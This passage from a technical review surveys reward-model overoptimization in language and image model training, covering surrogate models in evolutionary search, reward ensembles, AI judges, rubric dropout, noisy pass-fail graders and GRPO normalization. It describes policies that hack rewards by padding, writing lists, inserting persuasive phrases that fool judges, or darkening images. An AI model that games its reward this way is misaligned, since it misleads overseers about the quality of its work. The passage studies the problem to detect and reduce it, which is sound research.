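where the brackets mean rounding down. With cycles of ten generations, a minimum of one and a maximum of nine, an error at 60 percent of the limit leads to five generations with the true function. The minimum is usually one, so that the algorithm always has some recent evidence of the surrogate's accuracy. This evidence is local, because it comes from the area where the population currently is, but that is also where the next generation will be. For the same reason, retraining gives more weight to designs that resemble the ones the algorithm is likely to produce next.

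They applied this to a turbine blade, with one network predicting the pressure loss and another the angle of the outflowing air. The search ran for 185 generations and called the simulation 874 times. Without surrogates, the same number of calls covered only about 73 generations. The pressure loss was 0.110 with surrogates and 0.113 without, where lower is better, and the angles were almost identical. Since the search with surrogates had converged by about generation 120, Jin and Sendhoff estimated that surrogates reduced computation by over 30 percent. That is useful when each simulation takes hours, but never calling the simulation would save much more.

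A trust region limits where the search can go. In the version Jin and Rasheed describe, the region starts as the range of the surrogate's training data. The algorithm searches inside it using the surrogate, then evaluates the result with the true function and compares the real improvement with the predicted one. If the surrogate predicted a gain of 10, the region can grow when the real gain is 9 and shrinks when it is 1. A related method keeps the search in a box around the best design so far and sets the box's width from the spread of the nearest known designs.

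The KL penalty in language-model training has a similar purpose, since it keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is more reliable. But if $\beta$ is fixed, the penalty's weight stays the same whether the reward model's predictions are right or wrong. A trust region can adjust to prediction errors, but only if true scores are available.

### When a surrogate's errors help

A surrogate's errors can make a search stall or converge to a false optimum, but they can sometimes lead to a greater improvement than the true function would have produced. *Curse and Blessing of Uncertainty in Evolutionary Algorithm Using Approximation* (Ong, Zhou and Lim, 2006) named the first effect the curse and the second the blessing. The definitions given here come from *Evolutionary Optimization for Computationally Expensive Problems* (Lim, 2009).

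Lim illustrates both with a function of one variable that has several dips. A flexible curve drawn through a few known points bends sharply between them and creates a false minimum, where the search stops. A low-order polynomial can't follow the dips, so it smooths them out and keeps only the overall slope. A search on the polynomial passes over dips that would have trapped a search on the true function.

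The polynomial's fixed errors remove a dip that could trap the search, whereas noise that is redrawn at each evaluation leaves the dip in place but can free the search through a lucky score. The model is also too coarse to show most small improvements, whether real or spurious, so the search has to be finished with the true function or a more detailed model.

Nobody knows in advance which surrogate will suit a new problem, so Lim's method runs two local searches from each starting design. One uses a weighted average of several surrogates, which is meant to be accurate, and the other uses a smoothing polynomial. Lim argues that the evolutionary algorithm can still converge to the true optimum because the surrogates are used only in these local searches. In a later review, Jin, Wang and colleagues write that surrogate errors are inevitable when data are limited, and that these errors may mislead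 a search but can also help it.

Smoothing works only if following the learned model's overall trend leads to better solutions. If a reward model favours long answers, that error is part of the trend, and smoothing would not remove it.

### Asking people again

Evolution control for a reward model would mean asking annotators to judge responses from the current policy and retraining the reward model on their answers. Jin cites two early projects that modelled a human evaluator's opinions, but lists both among the searches that never used the true function again, so the early work on human judges offers little guidance here.

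A training run with 1,000 updates, each using eight responses to each of 64 prompts, produces 512,000 responses. Under the rule of thumb from engineering, annotators would have to judge 256,000 of them. Judging only the highest-scoring response to each prompt would still take 64,000 judgments. Retraining makes smaller samples worthwhile, because correcting the score of one overlong answer can also lower the scores of others.

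A simulation also gives the same result each time, whereas annotators disagree with one another and make mistakes. Averaging over many annotators removes their individual errors but not the preferences they share, such as a liking for confident answers. Their judgments are therefore an approximation of quality, just as the simulation that replaced the wind tunnel was an approximation of it. Asking annotators again can correct the reward model's errors about their judgments, but not their shared errors about quality.

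New labels are also much better at exposing a false optimum than at removing a spurious fine distinction. A few annotators are enough to notice that the policy has drifted into bad answers that the reward model scores highly. But if 100 annotators must each choose between two equally good answers, the vote will typically be about five percentage points off an even split. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of about 0.2, as large as the typical error in the illustration above. Halving that gap takes 400 votes on the pair.

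## Averaging over reward models and AI judges, 2022 to 2026

To find out when a policy begins to exploit a reward model, researchers need true scores throughout training, but collecting that many from people would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

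The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, the gold score follows these fitted curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early benefit of optimization, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly that benefit wears off. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve based on experiments with N up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for N up to 60,000.

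Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

Random error alone can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error are both normally distributed. Regression to the mean then makes the expected gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but doesn't make it fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have a different distribution or something besides independent noise contributes. An error tied to a harmful feature, such as padding, would be enough to cause the decline.

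Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to find out how the gain depends on the amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the gain in gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the attainable gain by only about 41 percent. The fit had an $R^2$ of 97 to 99 percent.

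The explanation is similar to the one for tournament selection. The best of $N$ independent draws from a bell curve is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-$N$ has a KL divergence $K$ of about $\log N$, so the gain grows as $\sqrt{K}$ until the comparisons no longer contain enough information to pick the winner.

Aouad and colleagues proved an upper limit of this form for any method of using the comparisons. In their setting, averaging several reward models trained on the same data can therefore bring a policy closer to the limit but can't raise it. Their proof assumes the true rewards of different responses are independent, whereas a real reward model can generalize from one response to similar ones.

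### A low average error is not enough

Developers usually check a reward model by its average error on held-out data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can be that accurate and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems persist when training penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model.

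A reward model with a small average error can still lead to a bad policy, because optimization changes how often each response occurs. Suppose one response in 100,000 is a padded answer that the reward model overrates by 10 points. This adds only 0.0001 points to the average error. If all other responses score about zero, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.5$ multiplies the odds of the padded answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The policy then writes padded answers almost every time.

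If a reward model overrates a padded answer, scoring the answer again won't expose the error, because the model returns the same number. A second score can add information only if something about the grader changes. Researchers have varied the reward model's training, the parts of the network in use, the text that an AI judge generates before its verdict, and the list of criteria.

### Ensembles of reward models

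An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on identical data, varying only the order of the data and the random starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. They tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

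In this invented example, one model overrates response A, all five score response B correctly, and all five overrate response C.

| Response | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 from each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 5 from each | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean ranks A above B, and the two cautious rules correctly reverse that order. All three rules rank C above both, although it is the worst response.

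Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the training labels, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75 percent of the time.

In best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy labels. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization with either kind of label, but under the plain mean with noisy labels, the gold score still rose and then fell.

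Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20 percent when the reward also penalized variance. This suggests that training on the mean moved the policy towards responses that only some of the models overrated.

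Adding a fifth model to an ensemble of four usually helped little. Correlated errors would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for shared errors puts the average's error at 79 percent of a single model's with four members, 77 percent with five and 71 percent with an unlimited number.

Ensemble members trained on the same labels inevitably share some errors, because they all learn from the annotators' arbitrary choices between equally good answers. Averaging can reduce the differences in how the members generalize from those choices, but it doesn't remove the errors they share.

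### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested ensembles on human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They also varied more of the training, pretraining five language models from scratch with different random seeds and then fine-tuning each one five times as a reward model. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

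The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Equal accuracy on pairs is therefore weak evidence that two models make the same fine distinctions among a policy's best responses.

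Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, and they tended to overrate the same responses. An ensemble with five different pretraining runs was correspondingly more useful than one that varied only the fine-tuning. In best-of-N on the Reddit summaries, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy at these rates:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
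| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90% |

Eisenstein and colleagues measured these wins with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, so that model may share some of the ensemble's errors. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those preferences. Its ratings confirmed that ensembles helped, but showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores did.

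The ensembles failed when all their members favoured the same feature. In the data for a helpful assistant, lists made up about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The annotators had shown no overall preference for lists, but the reward models had learned one, and averaging over models from five separate pretraining runs did not remove it.

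The other tasks had similar problems. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. The ensemble members gave these summaries similar rewards, so a penalty for disagreement offered little protection.

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two verdicts but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Reinforcement learning can move a policy into those areas.

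*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states the assumption behind penalties for disagreement, which is that the expected size of the reward error has an upper bound that rises with disagreement among models and among annotators. If the bound is tight, agreement means that the error is small. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer cases of reward hacking, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, with an ensemble that estimated the value of actions. Language reward models agreed on the list habit and were still wrong.

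### Cheaper ways to vary a reward model

Running five reward models takes five times as much computation as running one. Rame, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by fine-tuning several reward models from the same pretrained network and averaging their weights into a single network. On a summarization task, a policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4 percent of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model.

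Weight averaging relies on the reward models having the same pretraining, which keeps their weights compatible enough for the average to work as a network. But shared pretraining also limited the weaker ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues. Weight averaging can smooth out differences between fine-tuning runs, but it can't use separately pretrained models to correct errors from pretraining.

Other ensembles share most of the network and vary only a small part. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some whose members differ only in their output layers, and others that use LoRA to train a small set of added weights for each member. It cites an earlier comparison in which the LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better. A plausible reason is that output layers differ less from one another when they read the same internal features.

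A single reward model can also produce different scores to average, using a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, normally only during training. If it stays on during scoring, each pass uses a different part of the network and can return a different score.

Monte Carlo dropout varies the network at random, but all the partial networks come from the same training run. If most of them have learned to reward lists, averaging a thousand passes only measures that preference more precisely. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the method may fail in the same way as ensembles, because it doesn't account for how far a response is from the training data.

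### Asking an AI judge again

Developers increasingly use a general language model as a judge, with written instructions to grade a response or compare two. Such a judge often generates its verdict by random sampling, so repeated requests can give different results, and this part of its error is new random noise each time.

How much the verdicts vary depends on the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) summarizes earlier measurements, in which judges run on researchers' own machines gave identical verdicts at a temperature of zero but varied substantially at higher settings. OpenAI's GPT-4o was not fully consistent even at zero.

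Comparing how much a judge's scores vary from run to run with how much they differ from other judges' scores helps in deciding whether to ask the same judge again. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, measured both. When one judge scored the same answer ten times, the standard deviation was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on which quality was being scored. Across three different judges, it was between 0.100 and 0.221.

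If we take the larger figure from each range and treat 0.221 as the typical size of a judge's own bias, a single score has an error of about 0.228. Averaging ten scores from one judge reduces this only to 0.222. With the same number of requests, averaging one score from each of ten judges would reduce it to 0.072 if their biases were independent.

Some disagreement between judges has no effect on a policy. In *MÖVE*, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 for faithfulness to the source, and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. If that gap is the same for every answer, it doesn't affect GRPO, because only biases that differ between answers to the same prompt can change the training.

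AI judges also share biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) asked AI judges and people to rate how verbose responses were. The AI ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. People seem to have considered more than length, such as whether the extra words were useful. Adding more AI judges that rely on length would make their average more stable without bringing it closer to the human ratings.

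*CyclicJudge* (2026) likewise separates random noise from systematic judge bias, and cites work by Dorner and colleagues on fundamental limits to how much more judge queries can improve accuracy. When two answers are equally good, repeating the comparison many times can even be misleading, because a judge with a slight preference for, say, bullet points then consistently favors the answer that uses them.

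### Hiding part of the rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as naming a drug's side effects or using clear language. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an AI judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that policies learn to satisfy the judge without improving their answers. They tried to prevent this by changing the criteria during training.

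At each training step, the method removes a new random part of the rubric for each prompt. It scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific questions, with rewards from GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score served as the gold score. That judge cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, which made it too expensive to grade every training response.

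Without dropout, the largest model's gold score on the medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. The table shows gold scores for all the models. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions and model size | Peak, full rubric | Late, full rubric | Late, about 30% hidden | Late, about 50% hidden |
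|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Hiding criteria improved the late score in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. But in every row, the peak without dropout is higher than any of the late scores. The peaks are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many measurements, but that can hardly explain a gap of ten points on the science questions. Stopping at the peak would help more than dropout alone, if the peak could be identified. Dropout is most useful when a judge good enough to find the peak is too expensive.

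Scores still declined with half of the rubric hidden. On the science questions, the largest model lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Extending training to two full passes through the data did not close the gap between the methods. Each condition had only one run, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

Rubric Dropout works differently from averaging. Before GRPO's standardization, a response's average advantage over many random selections is the same as with the full rubric, apart from a constant factor. An undeserved advantage therefore keeps the same share of the average. What changes is the variance. If the selection drops each criterion with probability $f$, the variance is

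$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the response's lead over the group average on that criterion.

Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion is independently hidden half the time, both responses lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion gets a less reliable reward than an answer that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

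The policies' responses fit this account. Late in training, policies trained with the full rubric produced mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all their responses to the science questions reached the length limit. Dropout kept responses more varied, and the gains were largest on criteria that required substantive content.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because when one is removed, the other can still reward the same shortcut. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only 25 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the gold score further at every model size. Removing 60 percent of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than removing none.

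### When errors really are random

Some rewards are simply pass or fail, for example when a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. A random error then turns a pass into a fail or the reverse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such errors only slow learning or also change what the policy learns. Their answer depends on one number:

$$J=\text{share of correct answers that pass}-\text{share of wrong answers that pass}$$

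A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1, and a grader that guesses has a $J$ of 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so correct answers have an average advantage that is $J/\sigma$ higher than that of wrong ones. If $p$ is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

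Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If it is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. This requires the policy to give some correct answers at the start, since otherwise it has none to reinforce.

For example, take a grader that passes 70 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, so that $J=0.3$. When half the policy's answers are wrong, the policy learns about 30 percent as fast as it would with a perfect grader. The difference grows later in training. With a perfect grader, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, but if the grader sometimes rejects correct answers, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$. Halving the remaining error then takes twice as many total steps, compared with about 1.4 times as many with a perfect grader.

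Repeated grading helps with such errors, but it may not be the best use of compute. Grading each answer three times and taking the majority verdict raises $J$ from 0.3 to 0.43. If generating an answer takes much less compute than grading it, making three times as many updates with single grades would bring more progress. Larger populations have a similar advantage over resampling in some evolutionary algorithms.

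Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial grading errors. As predicted, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Their analysis also shows that even when a grader treats all correct solutions alike, the one that was most likely at the start eventually replaces the others.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found the same factor, which they write as $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the rate of false passes and $\rho^-$ the rate of false fails. But they proved that random errors also lower the final accuracy. The two results are compatible because El Mansouri and colleagues include a KL penalty, which the main analysis by Rad and colleagues leaves out. Noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty that pulls the policy back.

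How much this matters depends on the penalty. Suppose the starting model is right 20 percent of the time and the grader again has a $J$ of 0.3. With a strong penalty of $\beta=1$, the formula of El Mansouri and colleagues gives a final accuracy of 68 percent for a perfect grader and 31 percent for the noisy one. With $\beta=0.1$, final accuracy is above 99 percent even with the noisy grader.

Estimating the two error rates of an existing reward model and correcting the updates for them improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

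Both analyses assume that every wrong answer to a prompt is equally likely to pass, which is often untrue of real graders. El Mansouri and colleagues mention AI judges that accept wrong solutions containing a persuasive phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step."

Suppose a grader passes 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of ordinary wrong ones, but also passes every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. Let $J$ be the pass rate for correct answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones. If 1 percent of wrong answers contain the phrase at the start of training, $J$ is about 0.79, so the grader looks reliable and its average error rate would not reveal the problem. But wrong answers with the phrase pass more often than correct ones, so training makes them more common. Once all the policy's wrong answers contain the phrase, $J$ is −0.1 and training favours wrong answers.

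### Which errors averaging removes

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between the scores it combines.

| Method | Errors it reduces | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Asking one judge repeatedly | Variation between runs | The judge's consistent biases |
| Asking different judges | Also biases specific to one judge | Biases the judges share |
| Dropout within a reward model | Differences between parts of the network | Whatever most parts have learned |
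| Different fine-tuning runs, or their averaged weights | Accidents of fine-tuning | Errors from shared pretraining and labels |
| Different pretraining runs | Also accidents of pretraining | Errors from shared labels and similar extrapolation |

Rubric Dropout is missing from the table because it leaves the average reward for a shortcut in place and only makes it less steady.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how a consistent preference for a harmless feature can spread in a deployed model. It attributes the increasing mentions of goblins and gremlins by the company's models to a reward signal. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions.

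OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. A single goblin metaphor has little effect on the quality of an answer, so much of the difference in scores was probably spurious. But the difference was consistent, so scoring the outputs again with the same reward and averaging the results would not have removed it. Averaging in other reward models might have reduced it, provided they didn't also score creature words higher.

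During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions, even though it was the Nerdy personality that earned the reward. Some of the model's outputs later became training examples, which could reinforce the habit. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

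## How group normalization enlarges small reward gaps, since 2024

GRPO turns the scores of a group of responses into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a reward model scores four responses to a prompt 0.800, 0.802, 0.804 and 0.806. The mean is 0.803 and the standard deviation is about 0.0022, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the responses to another prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the gaps are a hundred times as large, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are the same.

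Because the scores in each group are divided by their standard deviation, multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. Unless the scores are all equal, the squares of the advantages average 1. In a group of two, the better-scoring response always gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, whether their scores differ by five points or by a thousandth of a point.

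The four responses with scores around 0.8 may well be equally good. If so, it would be best not to update the policy, but GRPO changes it as strongly as it does for the group with clear differences.

### Similarities to rank selection

Tournament and rank selection also ignore the size of a gap. Standardizing the ranks of four candidates in the same way always gives ±1.34 and ±0.45. GRPO gives these values only when the scores are evenly spaced, because it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps within a group. It therefore enlarges small gaps only in groups that have no large ones. If the best of the four responses scores 0.900 instead of 0.806, the advantages become −0.62, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73. The three lower-scoring responses now have similar advantages, whereas rank selection would still space them evenly.

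In an evolutionary algorithm, small gaps dominate selection only late in the search, but a GRPO update combines groups from many prompts. From the first step, some prompts will have answers that differ a lot in quality and others will have answers that are all equally good. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, meaningless gaps on the second kind of prompt influence the policy about as much as real gaps on the first.

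### A mild effect when answers are right or wrong

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards gives more weight to questions whose rewards vary little. They call this a question-level difficulty bias. In their setting, a response earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so rewards vary least on very easy and very hard questions. They note that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but it is usually done over a whole batch, which does not reweight individual questions.

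Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") is a corrected version of GRPO that removes the divisions by the standard deviation and by response length. The length division had reduced the penalty on each word of a long wrong answer. When a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on competition mathematics with each method, Dr. GRPO led to much shorter wrong answers. Removing the length division can explain that by itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by the standard deviation.

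With right-or-wrong rewards, that effect can't be very large in a small group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use the fact that if $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

In a group of eight responses scored 0 or 1, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards is 0.33 when one response is correct and 0.5 when four are. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore enlarges the reward gaps only about 1.5 times as much in the first case as in the second. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the average of $1/\sigma$ in training with groups of eight. It was 2.84 for a set of hard prompts, 17 percent higher than the 2.43 for easy ones.

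According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ gives very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than evenly split prompts, which carry the most information. But the evenly split prompts still have more influence overall. Bay and Yearick proved that the size of a group's update is proportional to $\sigma$ with the division and to $\sigma^2$ without it, if correct and incorrect responses differ to the same extent in each group. An evenly split group of eight responses then moves the policy 1.5 times as far as a group of eight with one correct response, compared with 2.3 times as far without the division.

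A group of eight responses has no effect on the policy if all are correct or all are wrong. Bay and Yearick calculated that this would happen to 44 percent of such groups on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with known success rates. If a reward model scored the same responses, almost none of these groups would be exactly tied. Some of the new gaps would be meaningful, since one correct solution can be clearer than another, but group normalization would enlarge the meaningless ones just as much.

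### Separating quality from error

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, extended the analysis to reward models by treating each score as true quality plus an independent error, as in the Miller-Goldberg formula. Normalization then divides by about $\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_E^2}$, where $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. The next table shows how much quality and error each contribute to the resulting advantages, measured as standard deviations, when $\sigma_E$ is 0.1.

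| Spread of true quality | Quality, with division | Error, with division | Quality, without | Error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.1 |

The division changes how much a group counts. It doesn't make the advantages within the group any less accurate, because dividing leaves the ratio of quality to error unchanged in every row. When all the responses are equally good, the division gives their errors ten times as much influence as the errors in the first row. Without it, the errors in both rows have the same influence.

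Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user requests, with eight responses per request scored by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4o then judged the trained models on two benchmarks. Removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7 to 52.6 percent, and the win rate on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 61.1 to 68.1 percent. It also made the model's answers slightly more varied.

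They made the same comparison on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Average accuracy on four competitions was 23.4 percent with the division and 23.5 percent without it. Li and colleagues attribute the similar results to these rewards having no noise. The limits on $\sigma$ probably contribute too, since they would keep the effect of the division small even if the grader made some mistakes.

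*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also found that removing the division improved results when training the same Llama model to state how sure it is of its answers. The average gain was 0.06, on a measure where earlier methods score about 0.67.

Both experiments used few models. Removing the division shrinks a group's advantages when its scores have a standard deviation below 1, which makes any KL penalty relatively stronger. Li and colleagues used a very weak penalty, so this is unlikely to explain much of their result.

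### Pictures that get darker as their scores rise

Training for image generators often uses learned scores. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers on GRPO for images and other media since mid-2025, and describes reward models for images as especially easy to exploit.

Pref-GRPO attributes much of this to an "illusory advantage". Images made from the same prompt often look alike and get nearly the same score, so dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges negligible gaps. Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising, but around step 160 the images became badly oversaturated. With another, UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were closer together and its images deteriorated sooner, as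 the explanation predicts, but two reward models are too few to establish a pattern.

Their remedy replaces scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues also ran a version that kept UnifiedReward and only converted its scores into win rates, which is a form of rank selection. They evaluated every version on 600 other prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

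| Reward used in training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 |
| Win rates from a pairwise comparison model | 69.5 |

Converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the darkening but added only 0.7 points to the benchmark score. Most of the improvement came with the switch to the pairwise comparison model as the judge.

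Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than the scores. But the method then divides the win rates by their own standard deviation, which cancels any benefit from the wider spread and enlarges small gaps at least as much as normalizing the scores did. If a judge ranks eight images consistently and never calls a tie, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The advantages are ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, even if nobody could tell the images apart.

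Win rates may help in a different way, by limiting how much an image gains from an extreme score, such as one it gets by exploiting the reward model unusually well. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above the rest can have an advantage of up to 2.65 under ordinary GRPO, but only 1.53 with win rates.

If the judge picks winners at random among equally good images, the advantages are still large, but they favour different features each time and mostly cancel over many prompts. If it always picks the slightly darker image, the win rates reward darkness on every prompt. If it could declare a tie and give each image half a win, all eight images would have a win rate of one half, and the group would have no effect.

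### A reward that stays large however small it is made

Developers often add a reward for some useful behaviour to the main reward for success, and expect a small coefficient to keep the added reward from dominating. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) showed that the division in group normalization can let it dominate anyway.

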